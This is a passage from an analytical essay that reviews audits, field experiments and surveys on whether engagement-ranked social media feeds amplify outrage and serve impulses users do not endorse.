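One possible explanation is that X promotes posts partly because they are popular across the platform. Epstein and colleagues also looked at the total likes, reposts and replies each post received, and found that the values in widely popular posts matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X promotes such posts, Democrats would see more that conflicts with their values even if they never replied to any of it. The error would then be treating other people's interest as theirs, which is different from treating anger as interest.

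Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that the reason for the difference between the parties is unknown. There may be more right-wing material on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The study observed people's feeds without changing them, and Epstein and colleagues write that testing the reply explanation will take experiments with more data. Nikita Bier's admission about angry replies supports that explanation more directly than any correlation in the study, though he gave no figures for 2024.

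### Changing only the watch time

In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) used a computer script to vary watch time and nothing else on YouTube's short-video feed. Audits of real users can't isolate one signal in this way, because people who watch a video for longer also differ in many other ways.

The audit used 1,000 starting videos on each of four topics: Russia in general, the war in Ukraine, China in general and the dispute over the South China Sea. A script ran twice from each one, scrolling through 50 recommended videos each time, without logging in and with no viewing history. In one run it watched every video for 3 seconds. In the other it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant the title was to the topic. GPT-4o, a language model, scored the titles from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly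 relevant). The script never liked, shared or commented on anything.

Dagtas and colleagues added up relevance over each run of 50 videos. The table shows the averages.

| Topic | Always 3 seconds | Longer for relevant titles |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 |
| War in Ukraine | 6.82 | 8.45 |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 |

For the two general topics, lingering on relevant videos roughly doubled the relevance of later recommendations. Even then, the average score was about 0.3 per video on the scale from 0 to 2, so most recommendations had little to do with the topic. Relevance increased much less for the two narrower topics, perhaps because YouTube had fewer suitable videos or grouped them with broader subjects.

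A script has no interests or emotions, so YouTube's system was responding only to how long the script spent on each video. The system would presumably respond the same way to someone who stopped at videos of the war because they were upsetting. Among these studies, this is the clearest demonstration that a recommender can treat viewing time by itself as a sign that a viewer wants more.

The audit by Dagtas and colleagues doesn't show how often inferring interest from watch time goes wrong for people. Its script always watched relevant videos for 60 seconds and others for 3, a twentyfold difference that the researchers describe as small. A person who stops once at a car crash gives a much weaker signal, and a logged-in account has months of other behaviour to weigh against it. More videos about Russia are also a reasonable guess for most viewers who watch video after video about Russia to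 the end.

The researchers did not control for the time of day or for which videos were trending, so some of the differences could have other causes, especially the small one for the South China Sea. They also used GPT-4o both to set how long the script watched each video and to score the results. If it wrongly counted cooking videos from Moscow as relevant to Russian foreign policy, the script would watch them for longer, YouTube would recommend more of them, and the relevance score would rise. The feed would still have followed the watch time, but towards cooking videos instead of foreign policy.

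## Field experiments that change what the feed shows

The YouTube script made it possible to vary watch time alone, but not to measure how users feel. In a field experiment, researchers change the feeds of some real users, chosen at random, and compare those users with others whose feeds they left alone. If the first group then sees more outrage, spends less time on the platform or feels worse, the change to the feed is the likely cause. Researchers can therefore test whether ranking by engagement amplifies hostile posts, and whether removing those posts makes people use the platform less or feel happier.

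### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders can rarely change how a platform ranks posts, but on Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, anyone can write a feed that other users can subscribe to. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) wrote three feeds and randomly assigned them to 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky. Participants kept their assigned feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

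The control feed was reverse-chronological. The engagement feed drew on the posts with the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and showed those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before. The third feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", was also designed for engagement, but it ranked political posts lower if they looked toxic or came from people who post more than five times a day, and higher if they looked constructive.

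These adjustments can be small and still matter. In a pilot, Brady and colleagues used this formula:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965T + 1.02C) / (T + C)

T and C are the probabilities that a reader would call the post toxic or constructive, as estimated by Google's Perspective software. For a post that is plainly toxic and not at all constructive, the fraction is close to 0.965, so 1,000 likes earn it the score that about 785 likes would earn without the adjustment. Even so, toxic posts fell from 4.3 per cent of the top 250 to 2.8 per cent, a difference of only about four posts. Their share of all posts was 2.9 per cent.

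In the full experiment, the engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that political posts increased by 57.3 per cent after the election. Toxic posts increased by only 13 to 17 per cent, according to notes on the paper from Fabio Giglietto's website. About 6 per cent of all Bluesky posts were toxic, so this is roughly one more toxic post in every hundred.

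The diversified feed consistently had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. William Brady, who led the study, says in Kellogg Insight that the team made no decision about content itself and only reduced the influence of extreme users. But the ranking formula penalised political posts for toxicity, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from limiting prolific accounts and how much from demoting toxic posts.

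Brady and colleagues assigned the feeds at random and controlled the ranking, so their experiment gives stronger evidence that ranking by engagement can amplify outrage than any audit does. However, they built the engagement feed themselves, and it only imitates the feeds of large platforms. It seems to have relied mainly on likes, and the public data behind it include comments and shares but not pauses in scrolling.

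The likes may have come from people who approved of what they saw, as may have happened with the toxic tweets in Bouchaud and colleagues' audit. If so, the likes aren't evidence that the feed mistook anger or morbid curiosity for interest.

### Whose reactions filled the feed

The participants' own behaviour also fits the theory poorly. The engagement group saw far more outrage, but its posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from the other groups', according to Northwestern University.

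Brady and colleagues predicted that engagement with toxic posts, negative posts and posts about social groups would all be higher in the engagement group than in the chronological group. In an analysis in their supplement, only engagement with posts about social groups was higher, by 0.51 percentage points. Engagement with toxic posts was 1.56 points lower, and engagement with negative posts was 4.39 points lower. If anger reliably produced engagement, people who saw more infuriating posts should have reacted to more of them.

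According to Giglietto's notes, only 13.6 per cent of the study's participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three quarters of this engagement. When a feed ranks posts by popularity across the platform, the tastes of such people influence what everyone else sees.

The supplement offers some support for this explanation. Throughout the study, posts from accounts that participants did not follow were more toxic than those from accounts they did follow (15.8 against 10.0 per cent at the peak). These figures seem to be average scores from the toxicity software, so they aren't comparable with the 6 per cent above. Brady and colleagues conclude that popularity across the platform did more to amplify toxic political posts than each user's own history did. But people may also follow politer accounts than average, which would produce a similar gap under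 any ranking.

If Brady and colleagues are right, the main error in the feed was using a small, excitable group's interest as the measure of everyone's. The same error may have affected Democrats on X in the audit of people's values.

The study can't rule out small changes in behaviour. Participants also had to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. In the journal's peer-review file, a referee who read an early version of the plan worried that people might log in, like the first post they saw and leave. Such likes would be much the same in every group. Because logins were required, the lack of any difference in weekly logins is weak evidence of whether people would have used a calmer feed less.

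### Hiding toxic posts

To find out whether removing hostile posts makes people use a platform less, researchers need participants who can come and go as they like. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues asked people to install a browser extension and then use Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as usual. The study had 742 participants, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers.

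For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group and left the other participants' feeds unchanged. According to a 2023 draft of the paper, software classed 6.6 per cent of the displayed content as toxic. The label covered anything rude, disrespectful or hostile, which includes far more than threats and slurs.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that people whose browser extension hid toxic posts spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. What these people wrote also became less toxic. Because platforms earn their money from advertisements, the result suggests that removing toxic posts would reduce their revenue, at least in the short run.

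The drop in time spent doesn't show that people valued the posts they could no longer see. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, and that people who engage more aren't necessarily better off. Someone who sees two neighbours insulting each other under a post about parking may spend ten minutes in the thread to find out what started it, and get nothing from it. Such a thread would be moreish in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

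However, curiosity is a different motive from anger, and a reader who opens the parking thread may be mildly amused. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the general claim that what people pay attention to can differ from what benefits them than for the narrower claim about rage.

Hiding toxic posts also leaves less to read, and a comment thread may make little sense without the rude remark that everybody is answering. Some of the hidden posts were probably insults that the user would have enjoyed. These losses could explain part of the drop in time spent. An experiment that replaced each toxic post with a polite one on the same subject would separate the effects better.

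### Five other ways to rank a feed

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five ranking algorithms, three chosen through a competition for new algorithms and two of their own. Their browser extension changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and replaced posts in some of those feeds. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking.

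The table shows what each algorithm did and the direction in which active time moved. Not every change was statistically significant.

| Algorithm | What it changed | Time on Facebook and Reddit | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Less | More |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | Less | More |
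| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that go against stereotypes of each party | Less | More |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | No clear change | Less |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources | Less | More |

Across the five algorithms, active time fell by an average of about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that the usual trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business may not hold on every platform.

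These averages are weaker evidence about hostility than they seem, because only one of the five algorithms deliberately moved toxic posts down, and it also moved kinder posts up. With that algorithm, as in the averages, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. But those who spent longer may have been enjoying the kinder posts, so we can't tell from this result what removing insults does by itself.

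In both experiments, people spent less time on Facebook, or on a group of platforms including Facebook, when researchers changed the ranking. The results for Twitter differ more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues circulated their first draft in December 2022, so they probably studied Twitter mostly as it was before Elon Musk's changes. Stray and colleagues studied X two years later. By then its ranking may have been worse at keeping people on the site, which would have left more room for an outsider to improve it.

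Another possible explanation is that people switched sites. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so somebody who found Facebook duller might have closed it and opened X, even if the new ranking on X was no more appealing than the old one. An experiment that changed only X could test this.

Neither extension worked on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People may also be more deliberate at a desk than on a phone late at night, when an unwanted quarrel is probably harder to leave. If so, both experiments could underestimate how much hostile posts prolong a visit.

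### Anger while scrolling

Time spent can't show how people feel. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked people how they felt while they were reading. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users completed a ten-day experiment with a browser extension that re-ordered their "For You" feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6 per cent of what people saw in the first three days, when the extension did not change the ranking.

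Over the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which then saw 91 per cent fewer of them than its control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts, which increased exposure by 23 per cent. Participants occasionally rated their emotions or their warmth towards the other party, on scales from 0 to 100, in a coloured post in the feed. They answered questions about the other party again in a survey the day after the experiment.

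| Difference from the control group, in points out of 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Adding and removing hostile posts had opposite effects of similar size, a pattern that chance would be unlikely to produce. Nearly three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

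The experiment changed participants' anger and sadness but not how calm or excited they felt. This is some evidence against the idea that people enjoy being riled up the way the hate-watching students did. But a person can enjoy a quarrel without calling the feeling excitement, and the experiment didn't measure amusement or satisfaction.

The timing of the questions affects how to interpret the five-point difference in anger. In the experiment that reduced exposure, the control group saw the question right after a hostile post. The treatment group saw it in the same place, but the extension had moved the hostile post away. The result therefore compares people who had just read a hostile post with people who hadn't. It is good evidence that hostile posts make readers angry, but not that the anger lasts.

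The extension added posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. A Democrat, for example, would have seen more posts by people hostile to Republicans. These posts still made people angrier. Readers in Milli and colleagues' audit seemed content to keep most posts of this kind, but Piccardi and colleagues did not ask whether their participants would have kept them too.

### Little sign of extra engagement

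Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they posted, replied, liked and reposted. If people stay on X because of hostile posts, removing nine in ten of those posts should have reduced at least some of these measures.

The results were too noisy to settle the matter. People shown extra hostile posts reposted 1.07 per cent of posts, compared with 0.52 per cent in their control group. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent in theirs. Both differences are in the direction the anger theory predicts, and neither is small, but a few people who repost a great deal could have produced them by chance. The like rates show the same pattern.

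| Share of posts that people engaged with | Control group | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts, fewer hostile posts | 0.74% | 0.46% |
| Reposts, more hostile posts | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Likes, fewer hostile posts | 4.96% | 4.15% |
| Likes, more hostile posts | 4.48% | 5.46% |

Another comparison from the same data fits the theory less well. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate political ones. On this evidence, a feed that ranks by engagement would favour political posts in general, and would show more hostility only because a third of those posts were hostile.

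This doesn't fit well with Rathje and colleagues' finding that posts naming the other side spread much further. But a post can name the other side without expressing four of the eight attitudes, so many of the posts behind that finding might count as moderate here. Piccardi and colleagues also measured engagement by the people in their study, while a share count counts shares by anyone the post reached.

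### Whether people preferred the calmer feeds

A calmer feed makes people less angry, but they may also find it dull. On Bluesky, people with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed did, according to Northwestern University. However, they rated the content itself as slightly less enjoyable, according to Giglietto's notes.

The wording of the questions may explain this difference. To measure enjoyment of the platform, Brady and colleagues asked people whether their experience was "positive and fulfilling" and whether they intended to keep using Bluesky after the study. To measure enjoyment of the content, they asked whether posts were interesting, engaging and relevant, and captured people's attention. People could have found the posts a little less gripping but been more satisfied with the platform as a whole.

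This is what we would expect if ranking by engagement gains attention but shows people somewhat less of what they endorse. But the result comes from one platform after one election, and most Bluesky users lean left. Many had just seen their candidate lose and may have been unusually glad to have a break from politics.

The five algorithms tested by Stray and colleagues made people's experience of social media very slightly worse. A combined score from four survey questions about the previous two weeks declined by an average of 0.038 SD. Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) were mainly responsible. The algorithm that moved toxic posts down caused no statistically significant decline.

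Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting and that people dislike posts that contradict their preconceptions. These two algorithms also added posts from accounts users did not follow, perhaps displacing posts they valued. So people seem to have objected more to what the researchers added than to the loss of hostile posts. None of the algorithms measurably changed well-being.

Unlike ratings of single posts, surveys about a whole feed depend on how well people remember and average what they saw. In the Bluesky experiment, people in every group greatly overestimated the share of toxic political content on the platform. Before the election, the engagement group's estimate was 3.75 points lower than the chronological group's, even though its own feed contained more toxicity. If people misjudge how much hostility a feed contains, their answers may not show whether they liked it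 more because its hostility changed.

### Switching a platform's ranking on or off

Other experiments compare a platform's own ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and the political content in their feeds changed substantially, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

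Gauthier and colleagues suspected that removing a ranking algorithm might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid Americans on X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the algorithmic feed was a change for them.

Among these users, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who already had it had no comparable effect on opinions, and the fall in engagement (0.06 SD) was not statistically significant.

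The accounts that people follow help to explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some of the people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Of the users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The new followers kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds would still show some of what it had first suggested.

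Milli and colleagues' audit could not detect this carry-over, so it may have understated the algorithm's influence. But people may have followed these accounts because they were glad to find them, and Gauthier and colleagues did not ask participants whether they regretted following any of the accounts.

Switching X's algorithm on or off did not significantly change life satisfaction or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Stray and colleagues list three more experiments, on Meta's platforms, that had no effect on polarization. Researchers limited reshared posts in one, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources in another, and removed political advertisements in the third.

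### Small effects that large experiments can miss

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party by a little over two points out of 100. The five algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap between the parties by about 1.5 points and reduced a broader measure of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. These results may be consistent with the experiments that found no effect, because effects this small are very hard to detect.

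The margin of error for a difference between two groups, in SDs, is roughly

1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Gauthier and colleagues had 1,841 and 1,918 people in the two groups that began with the algorithm. The formula gives a margin of 0.064 SD, more than twice the effect that Stray and colleagues found. Adjusting for people's answers before the experiment reduces the margin to about 0.038 SD, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers. A true change of 0.027 SD would still usually go undetected.

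A referee for the Bluesky study made the same point in the peer-review file. An earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD on affective polarization, which the referee considered large for this field.

The experiments also differed in how much of the feed they changed. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts. The audits showed that switching to a chronological feed changes much more, including the number of news reports and advertisements. Some of these changes could make people warmer towards the other party and others could make them colder, so the overall effect could be small.

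### How anger can fade without changing attitudes

An experiment may find little or no effect on attitudes even if the posts made people angry at the time. Anger is a reaction to something that has just happened, while a person's opinion of the other party usually comes from years of news, conversations and elections, so one more rude post changes it very little, especially if it tells the reader something they already believed. A woman who has thought for ten years that a senator is a liar may be furious about his latest lie without thinking any worse of him afterwards.

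Affective polarization questions measure feelings towards a party or its supporters, so they could also completely miss anger that has another target. The nurse who was furious about cuts to her hospital may feel as warmly as before towards a brother-in-law who votes for the party behind the cuts.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how both results could be true. Suppose a hostile post raises anger by 5 points and half of that disappears every 20 minutes. Two hours later, less than 0.1 points remain. Suppose the same post also lowers warmth towards the other party by 0.03 points, and half of this disappears every five days. No survey could detect such a small effect from one post. But if n posts a day each lower warmth by w points, and the effect has a half-life of h days, the total eventually settles at

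n × w × h / ln 2

With 15 hostile posts a day, that is about 3.2 points. If the posts then stopped, warmth would recover by 2.0 points in a week, close to what Piccardi and colleagues observed. Their extension removed roughly 15 posts a day from the average participant's feed, but I chose the other figures to produce a similar result.

The match therefore shows only that the same posts can cause both brief anger and a slow, slight change in attitudes, and is not evidence for the half-lives.

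It is unclear whether such a change would last. Piccardi and colleagues asked about the other party just one day after the experiment, when the old ranking had barely returned. They found no lasting effect on emotions, but the later survey asked people how often they had felt each emotion on social media during the past week, on a five-point scale. That question is much less sensitive than asking how angry someone is right now, so it could have missed a real difference.

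Averages can also hide larger effects on a few people. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people overestimate how much problematic content the average user sees. If most users see little hostility and a small group sees a great deal, removing it could have a noticeable effect on that group but barely change the average.

All these experiments changed only what participants saw. Creators still got their usual rewards for provocation, so the experiments left out the feedback loop between ranking and creators. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than theirs did, because journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt to it. That is plausible, but an experiment on individual users can't test it.

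## Surveys and choices about which reactions people endorse

The field experiments show that hostile posts make people angry. It takes a longer argument to conclude that feeds serve impulses people don't endorse:

1. People engage with hostile posts.
2. Those same people say they don't want such posts.
3. What people say is a better guide to what they endorse than what they do.
4. A feed that ranks posts by expected engagement therefore serves impulses that its users don't endorse.

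The studies of sharing and the audits support the first claim fairly well, although on Bluesky the people who saw the most outrage did not engage more with toxic posts. The second claim has to hold for "those same people" because if some people engage with hostile posts and others object to them, the feed may be bad for the people who object, but it hasn't mistaken anyone's anger for interest.

### Wanting a post and wanting to want it

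In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of what it means to endorse a desire. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a man may want to answer an insult and also wish he didn't want to.

Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. One hates his addiction, fights the craving and loses. Another is happy to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third follows his craving without caring whether he has it, and Frankfurt called such a person a "wanton". All three take the drug, so no one could tell them apart from a record of their drug use.

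On this account, people endorse engaging with a post if, on reflection, they are content to act on the desire that made them engage. This doesn't depend on whether they enjoy it. The nurse who was furious about the cuts at her hospital was content to be angry, while someone who enjoys arguing with a stranger may wish she didn't.

Some users probably have no second-order desires about their feeds, meaning they have no view on which posts ought to attract them. A feed can't go against a desire that a person doesn't have, so the argument doesn't apply to these users.

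Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it's unclear why it should count as what the person really wants. It might be just a wish to seem respectable. Evidence of endorsement is therefore more convincing if the second-order desire lasts, or if people will give something up to act on it.

### A survey about what should spread

The most direct evidence that people object to hostile posts is an opinion survey by Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2023), *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*. It asked 511 Americans about several types of content, using a sample that matched the population on age, gender and race or ethnicity. According to Rathje and Van Bavel's *The Psychology of Virality*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each type does go viral, and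 that it should.

People thought that divisive content, moral outrage and misinformation spread widely but shouldn't. They thought the opposite about accurate, nuanced and educational content. Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed, as did heavy and light users of social media.

But respondents said what they thought should go viral on social media, not what they wanted in their own feeds. Someone may like to read attacks on the other party and still sincerely think the country would be better off if those attacks didn't spread.

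The labels also affect the answers. Hardly anyone will say that misinformation should go viral, because the word implies a judgement. People who share an attack on a politician they despise may not consider it divisive and may even call it accurate.

Asking people about particular posts avoids both problems, and the gap is then much smaller. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, readers still wanted most of the political tweets the algorithm chose. Ranking tweets by readers' ratings reduced hostile ones, but mostly those attacking the reader's own side.

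### Whether the people who engage are the people who object

Suppose a platform has 100 users. Ten enjoy attacks on the other party, and each shares 18 such posts a month. The other 90 want calmer posts, and each shares one a month. Nobody shares anything against their own wishes. Attacks still get 180 of the 270 shares, or two thirds, although nine in ten users don't want them.

*Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* (Heltzel and Laurin, 2024) examined 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively. But the 856 members of the public whom the researchers asked preferred, if anything, the constructive tweets.

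Two further studies supported two explanations. One is that the people who often react to politicians' tweets are an unrepresentative minority who really prefer the dismissive ones. The other is that the rest of the public admit they would also reward dismissive tweets more, although they disapprove of them.

Only the second explanation supports the argument from unendorsed impulses, because it involves people reacting in ways that conflict with their own judgement. In the first, the feed serves a small group's tastes to everyone, as may have happened on Bluesky. Heltzel and Laurin found evidence for both, but the disapproving majority reported what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do on Twitter. People might also reward a dismissive tweet to support their side in a fight they wish weren't happening.

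Widely shared content is often not widely liked, a mismatch Rathje and Van Bavel call "the paradox of virality". One finding they review suggests that it can be detected from public data. Hostile tweets got more likes than other tweets but fewer likes per retweet, and tweets with a low ratio of likes to retweets also tended to get worse ratings from human judges. A tweet can therefore get many likes even if only a small share of the people who saw it liked it.

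### Designing a feed for somebody else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) deliberately selected people who clearly engage with content they say they don't want. Participants, who were Americans aged 18 to 24, had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react "instinctively and naturally". Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy sites and hyper-partisan pages. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

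Participants gave more coins to high-quality sources, but when scrolling they showed no clear preference between high- and low-quality ones. Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap between scrolling and coin choices if the person had engaged with low-quality news while scrolling but then gave that category no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who seem to have reached this test, 34 had a gap.

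That proportion may look high because the test was easy to meet. If the limit of one coin applied to each type of source separately, even people with no preferences would often have met it, because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts leave most posts with one. The instructions also asked people to follow their instincts in one task and deliberate in the other, which would probably produce a gap on almost any subject.

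Kim and colleagues then interviewed twenty of the people with a gap. Each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built that person's ideal feed from 15 posts. The researchers used imaginary users partly to discourage flattering answers, since participants did not have to describe or defend their own habits.

The resulting feeds favoured trustworthy sources and a mix of political views. They were also less similar to a ranking by the posts' original engagement than random orderings were. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement-ranked feed, which one participant called a "war zone".

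But the participants were choosing for an imaginary user, and people may choose differently for others than for themselves. One participant left out dark subjects because the user didn't "need to deal with something like this", which is how people talk about someone in their care. The interviews therefore show what these young adults think a good feed contains, but they are weaker evidence of what they want for themselves. People also tend to like what they have just made.

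Four of the 20 people built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so deliberately because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. They lacked knowledge rather than self-control, so asking them what they wanted would not have been enough to produce the feed they had in mind.

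The study also measured quality by the reliability of the source, which is separate from how hostile a post is. Accurate news will sometimes anger people who want it. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but promoted "negative vitriol between the parties".

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reordered people's Twitter/X feeds according to their own priorities among Schwartz's 19 values. A language model labelled the posts with these values, and software then moved each post up or down accordingly. The priorities came from a questionnaire in one experiment, with 141 people. In the other, 250 people set their priorities by moving controls and watched their feeds change.

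Participants then saw the new feed and the original without labels, and could tell which was which. This became harder as they combined more values, until the difficulty levelled off. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that people often set the controls in line with their personal values, which is some evidence that the stated values are more than passing answers to a questionnaire.

To see how much the ranking had changed, the researchers compared 188 re-ranked feeds with the originals using Kendall's τ:

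τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both feeds, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. τ ranges from −1, when one feed is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they match exactly. The average was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs kept their order.

A τ close to zero means that X's ranking was almost unrelated to the values people chose. It doesn't mean that the ranking went against them, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also give a τ of about zero. Recognising a feed that reflects one's values is also different from preferring to read it every evening, because people who value tradition may still find forty posts about it dull.

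### Paying to use an app less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, collected evidence that is harder to dismiss as mere talk, because people had to give something up. In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it on the spot.

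Limits were optional, but 78 per cent of people set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used the apps 22 minutes a day less than the control group. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

Setting a limit on tomorrow's scrolling comes close to Frankfurt's second-order desire, since the person expects to want to scroll past the limit and wants not to act on that desire. It also meets Watson's objection better than a survey answer does, because people wanted the limits for weeks and would pay for them.

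The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, apparently because using them less had weakened the habit.

Habit makes a self-control problem larger over time. A simplified calculation assumes that each minute saved in one period saves another 19/56, or 0.34, of a minute in the next. If better self-control directly saves 22 minutes a day, the total saving x eventually settles where

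x = 22 + 0.34x

which gives about 33 minutes. The researchers' full model, in which older habits also count, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use.

Individuals varied widely around that average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they used their phones.

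The estimate has several weaknesses. The participants answered advertisements and weren't representative, although adjusting for this raised the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so a tool people had to find in a menu would probably have had a smaller effect. The data also predate much of the growth of short videos.

The model also treats any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as a self-control problem. But someone who plans to spend 20 minutes online may find an old friend there, stay for an hour and be glad of it. The gains from cutting down were also small. Participants paid to cut their use scored 0.09 SD higher on a measure of well-being, mainly because they concentrated better, with no clear change in happiness or life satisfaction.

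The main weakness of the experiment as evidence about anger is that it measured time and not kinds of posts. If 48 minutes are 31 per cent of daily use, the total is about 155 minutes. Suppose people spend a tenth of that, about 15 minutes, on hostile posts. The 48 unwanted minutes could include all 15 or none of them. The experiment gives good evidence that people spend time on their phones in ways they don't endorse, but they may spend that time on posts that don't make them angry, such as videos of pressure washers.

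### Survey answers that flatter the speaker

Sceptics of surveys can point out that saying one dislikes outrage takes no effort and makes a good impression, while reading it for an hour means giving up that time. They can argue that behaviour is therefore better evidence of what people want than survey answers, which may reflect good manners. Rathje and Van Bavel reply that 70 per cent of smokers say they would like to quit, and that addiction explains why many go on smoking. But some smokers may say they want to quit because they are expected to.

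Flattering answers may well widen the gap between what people say and what they do, but they probably don't create all of it. If people mainly gave answers that made them look good, readers in the audit by Milli and colleagues should have rejected insults against the other party, but they kept most of them. Members of the public also admitted to Heltzel and Laurin that they would reward posts they disapproved of. Politeness can't easily explain people's willingness to pay for time limits either.

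The objection applies more strongly to the opinion survey, where people judged broad types of content and gave up nothing by choosing the respectable answer.

### Anger that people enjoy or put to use

Some people want to be angry. The students who enjoyed their hate-watching resemble Frankfurt's contented addict, and a feed that shows them another infuriating influencer correctly reflects their interests. No study described so far shows how many users are like this, so we can't assume that users usually don't endorse their angry engagement.

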